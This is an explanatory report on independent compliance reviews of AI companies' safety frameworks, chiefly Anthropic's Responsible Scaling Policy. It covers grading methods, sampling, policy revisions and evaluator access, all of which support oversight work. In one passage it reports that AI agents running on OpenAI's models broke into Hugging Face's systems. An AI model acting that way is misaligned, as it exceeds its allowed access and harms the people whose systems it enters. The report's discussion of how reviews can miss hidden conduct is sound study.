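# Independent Reviews of AI Companies' Safety Frameworks: Effects on Compliance and Trust

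## Safety frameworks and the reviews that check them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will identify, test for and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, or AI systems that escape human control. METR, a non-profit AI safety organisation, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework that September under the name Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published frameworks, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The companies write, interpret and revise these documents on their own authority.

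In a compliance review, an independent outside party assesses whether a company followed its safety framework. Supporters hope that such reviews will have two effects, which need separate evidence: companies will keep more of their commitments, and regulators, customers and the public will have better grounds for trusting the companies.

### What a framework promises, and who can see whether the company keeps it

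The core of a typical framework is a capability threshold, a level of ability that the company treats as dangerous, paired with the safeguard that the company promises to have in place once a model reaches it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, sets one such threshold at a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Once a model reaches this threshold, Anthropic must apply its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which guard against misuse of the model and against theft of its weights, the numerical files that make up a trained model, by attackers who do not work for a state. A typical framework also requires the company to test models on a schedule, write up the results, get a named officer's approval and inform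 the board.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps a similar threshold for chemical and biological weapons and commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. It also includes recommendations for the whole industry that are more demanding than Anthropic's own plans, and that the company says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic describes the goals in its published safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". A reviewer checking adherence therefore first has to identify which parts are commitments.

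Anyone can read a company's safety framework, but very few people can see whether the tests ran on time, whether the filters covered every product, or whether the responsible officer signed before the release. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes an information asymmetry between the people who implement a framework and essentially everyone else, including senior managers, directors and many employees, as well as customers, governments and rival companies. Security rules add to the problem inside a company. Anthropic used to share its full Risk Reports, the periodic assessments it publishes of its models' risks, with all staff who held regular clearance. Since July 2026, its policy has guaranteed the unredacted text to at least 200 employees, while other cleared staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic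 reasonably explains that some of the material is highly sensitive and the company is growing, but the change means fewer people can compare the full report with what they know.

Most of what outsiders do learn comes from the companies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the roadmap and the Risk Reports as gains in transparency but adds that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". In October 2024, Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* presented the company's first review of its own adherence, which Anthropic carried out itself. The lapses it listed included a round of evaluations that finished three days after a three-month deadline, and tests that left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. An outsider with only the published framework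 could not have spotted either lapse.

Anthropic also judged how serious its own lapses were (minimal risk in every case) and chose the remedy. For the late evaluations, part of the remedy was to lengthen the interval from three months to six, on the argument that rushing makes testing worse. That may well be right, but it means a company can close the gap between its promises and its conduct by changing either one, and a simple count of broken promises doesn't show which changed.

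### Compliance, adequacy and three other kinds of check

People in the field use "audit", "review" and "assessment" loosely, which hides real differences. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which examine whether a framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough to limit the risk. The term "adequacy review" also fits an outside judgement of a particular risk argument, such as a company's case that a model is safe to release.

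A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. An outsider can run one well and still learn nothing about whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

In a certification, an outside body attests that an organisation meets a standard that somebody else wrote. Anthropic, for example, is certified to ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. The certificate covers how the company manages security, but not whether it tested its latest model for biological risks when its RSP required.

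A company cannot decline a legally required audit, and the law sets the criteria. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires such audits of certain online platforms and search engines. Homewood and colleagues mostly use "audit" for checks of this kind and "review" for checks against an organisation's own rules. They add that audits tend to follow more formal procedures and offer more assurance. Anthropic similarly addresses the requirements of laws such as California's SB 53 in documents separate from its RSP, so a clean review under the RSP would not show that the company had obeyed SB 53.

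Suppose a company called Norvik writes in its framework that it will give each new model a 300-question multiple-choice test on dangerous biology before release. If the model scores 80% or more, Norvik will add filters that block such questions. The framework also says that the safety officer will sign the result and that the board will receive it within two weeks. Norvik's next model scores 71%. The officer signs the result, the board receives it on the ninth day, and Norvik releases the model without the filters.

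A compliance reviewer checks the dates, the signature and the score sheet and finds that Norvik kept every promise. An adequacy reviewer reads the same file and is alarmed, because the test questions cover textbook microbiology and reveal little about whether the model could guide a novice through laboratory work. Nobody at Norvik can explain why the threshold is 80%, either. So Norvik passes its compliance review and fails its adequacy review without either reviewer making a mistake.

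Conversely, a competitor with an excellent framework might skip the test in the rush to release, and an expert who read only the framework would still approve of it. A model evaluation would provide different information, for instance that Norvik's model scores 90% when a skilled tester writes the prompts. An ISO 27001 certificate, if Norvik had one, would be relevant to the risk of stolen model weights but not to the biology test.

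AI companies mostly describe using outside assessors for model evaluation and adequacy review. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sets out its members' practices in a report on third-party assessments. In model evaluation, assessors may re-run a company's tests to check the results, run their own tests, or attack the safeguards. In adequacy review, they may ask whether a biology test measures dangerous skill or only general knowledge, or trace the reasoning from the evidence to the claim that a model is safe. The report comes close to compliance in one phrase, where it says that an outsider might confirm that a company's evaluations "match internal requirements". It also acknowledges that reviewing an argument on paper has limits, because the documentation describes intended designs and shows the reviewer little of how they work in operation. A compliance review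 would have to examine how they work in operation.

### Who has promised a compliance review

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) relied on internal reporting and did not promise an outside review. A designated officer would report each quarter to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an oversight body for the company, on how implementation stood and where it was deficient (Anthropic, 2023). Version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, commits Anthropic to commission a third-party review, approximately once a year, of whether the company adhered to the policy's main procedural commitments. Anthropic said it expected to adjust the exact list of commitments because nobody had conducted this kind of review for such a policy before.

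The promise was still in version 2.2, and it is item 7 of section 4 in version 3.4. Anthropic states that the review "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore check that a Risk Report came out within its window of three to six months and that the board and the LTBT received it, but would not assess whether the report was right about the risk. The wording of some commitments makes this limit more important. For example, when a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises either to keep its practice in line with the description or to track and report noteworthy departures. If a safeguard lapsed for a month and Anthropic duly reported it, a reviewer might record that the company had complied.

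Version 3.4 also provides for an adequacy review, which it describes in far more detail than the compliance review. Outside experts read a private version of a Risk Report with few or no redactions, then comment publicly on its reasoning, the level of risk and whether the redactions in the public version are justified. Anthropic must arrange this review when a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge the conclusions. The LTBT can also request a review at other times, though that one may stay private. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, the LTBT approves the choice, and the policy calls for public comments within 30 days. The policy covers the compliance review in two sentences, which do not specify who may carry it out or what the reviewer may see.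 Anthropic promised in October 2024 to hold compliance reviews annually, which would make the first due around late 2025, but the wording does not oblige it to publish one.

The other promise comes from G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi that launched its framework in February 2025 (*Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern*, The National, 2025). G42 said in its press release that it would conduct internal governance audits and "engage in annual external reviews to ensure compliance". Homewood and colleagues take this as a commitment to have outsiders review adherence to the framework. That is the natural reading, although the sentence does not specify what G42 would comply with. The summary of the framework on G42's website mentions annual transparency reports and a governance board that oversees compliance, but not outside review.

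In May 2025 Homewood and colleagues named no other company. They did not claim to have surveyed all the frameworks, so their omission of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI is weak evidence about those three. They recorded a narrower commitment from OpenAI, to third-party audits of its security controls. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists consultation with external experts among the sources for its risk assessments, but advising on a risk is not the same as checking the company's conduct.

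Few companies appear to have gone further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 and found independent oversight mechanisms "largely absent". Seven of the twelve scored zero on the involvement of internal audit. A company could in principle have an outside review without an internal audit, but it would be odd to start with the outside review, since an outside reviewer works faster when an internal one has already kept records.

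### The claim, and what would settle it

Homewood and colleagues' central claim is that compliance reviews "likely" increase compliance with safety frameworks. They also expect the reviews to give assurance to people outside the company, including governments, customers and competitors, and to people inside it, such as directors and staff on unrelated projects.

The paper gives three reasons why a review could improve a company's conduct. Employees who expect an inspection tend to perform better and feel more accountable, outside reviewers notice breaches that the company has overlooked, and staff sometimes tell an auditor what they have not told their own management. But the paper also lists self-censorship by employees among the practical obstacles to a review. Whether employees are candid with a reviewer probably depends on the company, and reasoning alone will not settle the question.

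The studies that the paper cites as evidence that audits improve conduct come from other fields. They date from 2005 to 2021, and the first AI safety framework appeared in September 2023, so none of them can have measured adherence to one. "Likely" is a fair word for this kind of inference, but later writers would overstate the evidence if they changed it to "shown".

To test the claim about adherence, a researcher would need to compare how well a company kept its commitments under review with how well it would have kept them over the same period without review. The second can't be observed, so the researcher needs a substitute. One option is to use companies that were never reviewed, but those that volunteer for review may already be more careful. Another is to use the same company's earlier years, but frameworks change as companies learn, and extending a deadline from three months to six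 will improve the record even if the company works no faster. A better design would have the reviewer randomly choose some commitments to inspect this year and leave the rest for next year, provided that staff knew which were which.

Any such comparison also needs a measure of adherence that does not depend on the review. Suppose that two companies each break four of their forty commitments. One has a reviewer, whose report lists three of the breaches. The other has no reviewer, and its public record shows no breaches. Comparing the public records would wrongly suggest that reviews make companies behave worse. A list of the faults a reviewer found does not show whether the review improved adherence, and neither does a list of the faults the company then fixed, since it might have been about to fix them anyway. A clean report is also ambiguous, because the company may have fixed its faults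 in anticipation of the review or may have had none to fix.

Studying trust requires evidence both of whether a report deserves reliance and of whether people rely on it, since the two can differ. Two checks would help show whether a report deserves reliance: whether a second competent reviewer with the same access reached the same findings, and whether later leaks or incidents contradicted reports that had found no problems. Homewood and colleagues themselves warn that an inaccurate review could create a false sense of security. That is the most worrying outcome, because people would become less careful as a result of a mistake.

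People rely on a review report when it affects what they do. For example, a regulator might cut back its own inspection because a review was clean, or a customer might make a contract conditional on one. The paper cites research from outside AI suggesting that stakeholders tend to find independent reviews more trustworthy, but this finding is about how people see reports. Surveys in which people say they would welcome such reviews are even weaker evidence, because respondents can say this without committing to anything.

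## Turning written commitments into checks

Before a reviewer can report that a company kept a promise, someone has to decide what would count as keeping it. This is easy for a promise with a date but hard for much of the rest of a safety framework, and the choices made here can determine the result before the reviewer examines any evidence.

### Three methods of grading

Homewood and colleagues describe three methods, all of which start with a list of the framework's commitments. In the cheapest, the reviewer grades each commitment exactly as the company wrote it. The grade may be pass or fail, one of three levels (compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant), or, rarely, a statement of how confident the reviewer is that the company complied. Outsiders can follow the results easily because they can look up each graded sentence in the published framework.

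The weakness is that the reviewer must supply any standard the text lacks. One of the paper's examples is a promise to "solicit internal and external feedback on the capabilities report". If a company emailed the report to one friendly professor the evening before a release, one reviewer could pass the company and another could fail it, and both could defend their grades from the text. A company that receives only a fail also learns little about which part of its routine to repair.

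The second method translates the framework into controls, which are specific processes or technical measures whose presence a reviewer can check. The company, or a firm it hires, restates each commitment as an objective and lists the controls that support it. The company has to put the controls in place before the review starts. In the paper's mock example, the objective is that a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe, stays accurate after release. Five controls support it:

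- two named staff members monitor the safety case
- the on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents
- product managers have a system for sorting user feedback
- the company reviews its threat model every quarter
- staff meet to check the safety case after each release

The reviewer marks each control yes or no. Auditors in finance and technology routinely work this way, so a company can borrow existing standards and hire people who know them. Homewood and colleagues also expect staff to follow controls more readily than vague policy text, which is plausible, but they did not measure this. However, translating commitments into controls is expensive, the company may have to redo it before the next review, and a rigid list can slow the company's response to a new risk.

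As with the invented company Norvik, all five answers could be yes even if the safety case were wrong. A company that writes its own controls can make them easy to meet. An assurance report based on controls should print them next to the original commitments, so that readers can judge how well the controls reflect the commitments as well as whether the company met them.

The third method grades how mature a company's processes are on a five-level scale. For a commitment to forecast when models will reach dangerous capability thresholds, level 1 means the company does little or no forecasting. At level 2 it has described a process and repeats it, for example every quarter. At level 3 it runs the full process consistently and uses the forecasts in its decisions about preparedness. At level 4 it also brings in outside feedback and tracks how accurate its forecasters are. At level 5 its forecasters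 consistently perform as well as the best in the world. The company picks a target level beforehand, often level 3, and complies if it reaches it.

A maturity scale suits promises to do something continuously and well, which a yes or no describes badly. But building the scale takes a lot of resources, and a company may have to keep improving its processes indefinitely to stay compliant. The method can also favour process improvements where a single fix would be enough. Someone must also judge whether managers really use the forecasts. Software contractors for the US government often work with maturity scales, but few people have used them to assess compliance. Homewood and colleagues leave them out of all three packages they suggest to companies. The minimalist package grades the text as it stands, and the two more ambitious ones use a light and a comprehensive set of controls.

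### Working the clauses of one framework

Several promises in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) include numbers. Anthropic promises a window of three to six months for Risk Reports and access to the unredacted text for at least 200 employees. It also promises that each report will cover its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, and that the board will get quarterly updates on reports of potential noncompliance.

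Even these need some interpretation. A Risk Report published after ten weeks would be too early under a literal reading, though nobody would object. Anthropic sets no deadline for sharing the unredacted text, so a reviewer has to decide whether sharing it four months later counts as compliance. It is also unclear whether the company must notify the board when no employee reports anything in a quarter. A reviewer can settle such points in an afternoon if the company agrees to the answers before anyone looks at the evidence.

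Other promises are hard to check. For example, Anthropic promises to "strive to avoid" making a goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap less ambitious simply because the company cannot achieve it. A company can strive and fail, so a lowered goal would not prove that Anthropic broke the promise. The table gives a possible control and pass rule for this promise and for the one about coverage dates.

| Commitment | Control | Pass rule |
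|---|---|---|
| A Risk Report's coverage date is no more than 30 days before publication | A named employee records both dates. If publication slips past the limit, the employee moves the coverage date and the drafters add any models that have come into scope. | Pass if, for every report in the review period, the gap is 30 days or less and the report includes every model on public release at the coverage date. Otherwise fail. |
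| Anthropic strives to avoid lowering a goal simply because it cannot achieve it | Before a goal changes, someone outside the responsible team records the old and new wording, whether the new goal is easier (a later date, a narrower scope or a lower target), how far the work had got, and the reason for the change. | Pass if every changed goal has a record that predates the change, and no record of an easier goal gives inability as the only reason. The reviewer also classifies each change independently and reports any disagreement. |

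The first rule leaves little room for dispute because it sets a deadline. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) refers to the August 2026 report's "July 15th models". If 15 July was the coverage date, Anthropic had to publish by 14 August, and anyone can compare that deadline with the publication date.

The second rule is weaker, since a team that had given up on a goal could write down a better reason than the real one. But it turns effort that a reviewer can't observe into dated records that they can compare with other evidence. Anthropic already keeps some of the material this needs. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives old goals once the company has completed or "meaningfully modified" them. One was to build an internal method of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters that would match or beat all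 the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic set the goal in February 2026 with a target date of 1 January 2027, and recorded it as completed on 6 October 2026. A reviewer can easily confirm the dates, but it takes an expert to judge whether the internal findings met Anthropic's test of being "more substantial in aggregate" than the outsiders' findings.

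The phrase "strong argument" is even harder to check. It appears mostly in Anthropic's non-binding recommendations for the whole industry. It binds Anthropic in one scenario, where the company has or is about to have a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. A compliance reviewer can check that a written argument exists, that the right people approved it before the decision, and that somebody answered the objections in writing. An adequacy reviewer would have to judge whether the argument is strong, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that people's ideas of good risk assessment may differ greatly.

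Events in November 2026 tested the definition of "highly capable", which depends on a threshold for automated research and development (R&D). Anthropic considers the threshold met if it determines that its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or that AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. The second condition requires, roughly, that Anthropic observes or expects a doubled rate of progress. If a normal year's progress were equivalent to a ninefold increase in developers' resources, a doubled rate would be equivalent to about an 81-fold increase, or two years' progress in one.

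In its adequacy review, METR, which had access to a private version of the Risk Report, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. A compliance reviewer reading the text literally could hardly have found a breach, because the condition is that Anthropic *determines* that it has met the threshold, and Anthropic had not made that determination.

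Five days after METR published, Anthropic filed an amended share prospectus stating that it had now made that determination. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based it on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. But several duties depend on the words "highly capable", which the policy applies to a model, while the determination concerned a trend. A reviewer would have to decide whether those duties had begun before checking whether Anthropic performed them.

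Companies could make reviewers' work easier by replacing optional clauses with if-then commitments, as Homewood and colleagues recommend. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, for example, provided that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions. Anthropic could not violate that clause, but a reviewer could check one that named the circumstances in which it must consult an expert. Where the text stays vague, the reviewer can report that compliance is impossible to determine. This is less satisfying than a grade but more honest, and it shows the company which sentences to rewrite.

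### How many cases to examine

Reviewers who use controls seldom examine everything. In the procedure Homewood and colleagues describe, the assessor tests a random set of controls for each objective. A reviewer can also sample the cases under a single control. Anthropic, for instance, promises to promptly investigate every report of noncompliance from its staff and to document the findings. If there were several hundred reports, a reviewer might read only some of them.

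How much a sample can reveal is a matter of simple probability. Suppose that a share *p* of all cases break the rule. One case picked at random is clean with probability 1 − *p*. If the pool is large, *n* random cases are all clean with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of catching at least one breach is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5% of cases break the rule, a reviewer who samples 20 cases has about a 64% chance of catching at least one breach. Sampling 59 cases raises that chance to about 95%. Rarer breaches need far larger samples. If 1% of cases break the rule, a sample of 20 has only about an 18% chance of catching one, and reaching 95% takes 299 cases.

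After 59 clean cases, a reviewer can say that a breach rate of 5% or more would probably have shown up, but not that there were no breaches. The formula holds only if the reviewer picks the cases, the company's list is complete, and the reviewer recognises every breach in the sample. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, the 64% falls to about 40%. Readers cannot work any of this out from an assurance report that mentions "sample testing" without giving the size of the sample and the pool.

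Sampling works poorly for model releases. If a company releases eight models in a year and skips the required approval for one of them, a reviewer who examines three releases at random has a three in eight chance of catching the omission. Examining seven raises the chance to 87.5%, so a reviewer who wants to be 95% sure of catching it has to examine all eight.

The cases also differ in how much harm a breach could do. If Anthropic took too long to handle one staff complaint out of 300, that would be a flaw in a routine process. A single release without the promised safeguards could cause the catastrophe that the framework exists to prevent, even if the company had followed its rules for the other seven. The temptation to skip a step is probably greatest when the company is releasing its most capable model and competition is closest, and seven uneventful releases reveal little about what it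 would do then. A reviewer should therefore examine every release, every approval of a Risk Report and every decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is practical because there are so few of them.

### When the company changes the text

Anthropic revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. Such revisions can raise adherence without any change in conduct, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that the text stays the same.

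In its October 2024 self-review, Anthropic listed two shortfalls besides the late evaluations and the missing test techniques. It had replaced some placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the required "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin between the models it tested and the point at which a model would become dangerous.

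Anthropic addressed one of the four shortfalls, the missing techniques, mainly by changing its practice, and began to track such gaps systematically. It addressed the other three by changing the policy. It extended the testing interval, resolved the ambiguity about the tasks, and replaced the buffer with more general requirements, arguing that nobody yet knew how to predict a buffer with confidence. Anthropic said it had learned that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track compliance better. More flexibility makes breaches rarer because the text is easier to satisfy, while better tracking might well increase the number of breaches recorded.

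Anthropic revised its framework again in May 2025, the same month it first activated its ASL-3 protections. The new version, 2.2, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Anthropic said the dangers behind the standard did not warrant protection against such people. That may be correct, but a reviewer who compared Anthropic's security only with the new wording would have had no reason to mention the change.

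The largest revision came on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that commitment and the promise to pause that it implied.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the stricter safeguards were probably impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic said it could have defined those safeguards in ways that made compliance easy, but that this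 would have undermined the spirit of the policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi replied that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on and had made it harder for others to trust or coordinate with the company. He credited Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke the commitment in practice. In a second post, he called the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

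GovAI's commentary is more sympathetic. Its two authors worried that without the pause commitment Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they preferred honesty about constraints to promises that the company would not keep. They also pointed to an escape clause in a footnote of the old policy. From version 2.0 onwards, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. Much of the public seems to have relied on the headline promise, but a careful compliance reviewer would have graded Anthropic against the footnote, so the company could have passed while doing what most readers thought it had promised not to do.

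Anthropic then revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026. Not all the changes made it easier to comply with. Version 3.2 gave the LTBT its power to request outside reviews, and version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted something. Some changes are hard to classify as stricter or looser. In version 3.0, the threshold for novel biological weapons concerned models that could help skilled teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, it has included damage comparable to COVID-19, which makes it stricter, but it now requires a model that can substitute for a world-leading specialist, which makes it looser.

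The company's conduct can also be stricter than its framework requires. On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping the pause commitment, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the company's chief executive published that month, still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argued for slowing it down instead. Version 3.4 leaves Anthropic free to pause whenever it likes, but doing so would not count in its favor in a compliance review unless one of the clauses about competitors applied.

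When a company revises a commitment, a reviewer can grade the same conduct against both the old and new wording. In the table below, the first row describes a real case and the other three are hypothetical.

| Conduct | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic completes its evaluations three days after a three-month deadline | Breach (version 1.0) | No breach (version 2.0) |
| A Risk Report omits a model that Anthropic released ten days before publication | Breach (version 3.0) | No breach (version 3.4), if the coverage date precedes the release |
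| Only 250 of the staff with regular clearance receive the unredacted Risk Report | Breach (version 3.0) | No breach (version 3.4) |
| Anthropic redacts a passage from the public report without disclosing it | No breach (version 3.0) | Breach (version 3.4) |

If the company scores better against the new text than against the old, the difference came from the rewriting. The comparison takes some work, since a review of the twelve months to October 2026 would have to cover at least six versions of the policy. Anthropic makes it easier by publishing old versions and a changelog, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on what changed since the previous report. But the company promises only to publish a new version "prior to or on its effective date". It could therefore change a rule on the day it would otherwise have broken it, and a reviewer who looked only at the current text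 would record full compliance.

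## What reviewers can see and whom they can question

A reviewer may know exactly what would count as keeping a promise but still be unable to check whether the company kept it, because the company decides what the reviewer can read, test and ask.

### Four tiers of evidence

Evidence about a company's conduct comes in four tiers. Structural evidence shows that a team, role or policy exists. Procedural evidence shows the steps the company tells its staff to follow. Operational evidence shows what staff actually did, through logs, dated records and their own accounts. Technical evidence comes from examining the software or the model directly.

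Suppose the invented company Norvik now commits to running a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions in every product that uses its strongest model, and to having a trained employee look at each flagged conversation within 24 hours. Norvik could make several false claims about this commitment, and no single tier would expose them all.

| Tier | What the reviewer examines | False claim it would expose | False claim it would miss |
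|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation chart, job descriptions | "We have a team for flagged conversations", when Norvik never filled the posts | "The team has a 24-hour limit", when nobody set one |
| Procedural | Staff manual, escalation rules | "The team has a 24-hour limit", when the manual allows three days | "The team meets the limit", when staff ignore the manual |
| Operational | Time stamps on flagged conversations, staff interviews | "The team meets the limit", when there is a nine-day backlog | "The filter runs in every product", when one product lacks it and so never produces a flag |
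| Technical | Product settings, answers to test questions | "The filter runs in every product", when one product answers every test question | "The filter has run all year", when engineers switched it off for three weeks in March |

To catch the March outage, the reviewer would have to check operational records, such as the log of changes to the filter. If an engineer mentioned the outage in an interview, the reviewer would know to request that log.

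Compliance reviews depend most on operational evidence, which is awkward for a company to hand over. Norvik wrote its manual for people to read, but its logs contain customers' conversations and its staff's mistakes. Technical evidence matters more in model evaluations and adequacy reviews, but compliance reviewers also need it whenever a promise concerns a technical measure.

Anthropic gave METR three kinds of non-public evidence for its 2025 adequacy review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk: existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. A reviewer who depends on the company for such evidence can check whether the documents agree with one another, but will find it much harder to tell whether one is missing.

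Missing records have already caused trouble for reviewers. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI let METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes how a planned two-day visit grew to six days over three visits. The researchers noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They could ask for more because they had noticed the gaps, but a reviewer may not notice when a company withholds a whole category of records.

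### What the auditor takes on trust

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that show which assumptions readers must accept to believe an audit. The audits they describe cover both whether a company follows its own policies and how good its practices are, so a single audit could include a compliance review and an adequacy review.

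An AAL-1 audit examines a particular system for a limited time. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and draws conclusions mainly about that system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. At higher levels, the auditor makes fewer assumptions and covers the full range of relevant systems, organisational processes and risks. At AAL-4, the auditor checks continuously and can rule out any deception by the company that would materially change the conclusions.

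At Norvik, an AAL-1 auditor might test the filter in the products that Norvik listed. An AAL-2 auditor might compile the list from Norvik's internal systems and ask engineers what was missing. An AAL-4 auditor would have to establish that Norvik was not running an unfiltered copy of the model elsewhere, without relying on Norvik's word or on records that Norvik could have altered.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general. They regard it as the peak of current practice, so companies could adopt it without waiting for new methods. For the companies closest to the state of the art, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal. They note that higher levels of assurance cost more, which is a good reason not to demand the same level from every company.

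They call AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The Norvik example suggests why, since the AAL-4 auditor has to prove that something does not exist. To make these levels feasible, the paper calls for research on ways to analyse material that is too sensitive for the company to share directly, and for rapid growth in the number of qualified auditors. Several of its co-authors work for organisations that already assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have experience of the work and a professional interest in that growth.

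AAL-1 is a weak basis for a compliance review because an AAL-1 audit mostly supports conclusions about a system, and a compliance review also has to establish facts about the company, such as whether an officer signed before a release. An auditor at AAL-1 could ask to see the signature, but would depend on the company to say which releases needed one. A useful compliance review probably has to come closer to AAL-2.

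### Anthropic's three tiers of access

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms. Evaluators in the bottom tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them in public. Evaluators in the top tier have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

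METR is the only organisation in the top tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware and office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture.

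Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* attributes the last exception to Anthropic's fear of leaks, since evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The six evaluators work apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see their work.

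The exceptions are reasonable, but those for customer data and legal privilege could make it harder to check adherence. Conversations flagged by a safety filter are customer data, so an evaluator might have to rely on counts and time stamps. Legal privilege could be a bigger obstacle, because the most informative file on a suspected breach of Anthropic's RSP might be off limits if the company's lawyers led the investigation.

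METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content. The term "practices" is broad enough to include a breach of the RSP, but METR's freedom to report a breach does not oblige it to look for one. Press accounts of the arrangement describe risk assessment, not a check of each commitment.

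Anthropic had already named Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator in September. Faculty plans to evaluate models, test them adversarially (deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail) and assess whether they behave as intended. In October, the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators learn how its models work. New evaluators therefore start with less freedom to publish than METR has.

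### Whether six people are enough

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Krell replies that large banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and procedures established over decades. He adds that evaluators with an employee's access also receive as many documents as an employee does. Six people who were also designing their own tests would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and would leave some unread.

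Neither Anthropic nor METR appears to have answered him directly, though Anthropic concedes that the banking comparison is imperfect. Anthropic is also in talks with more evaluators, including Hugging Face.

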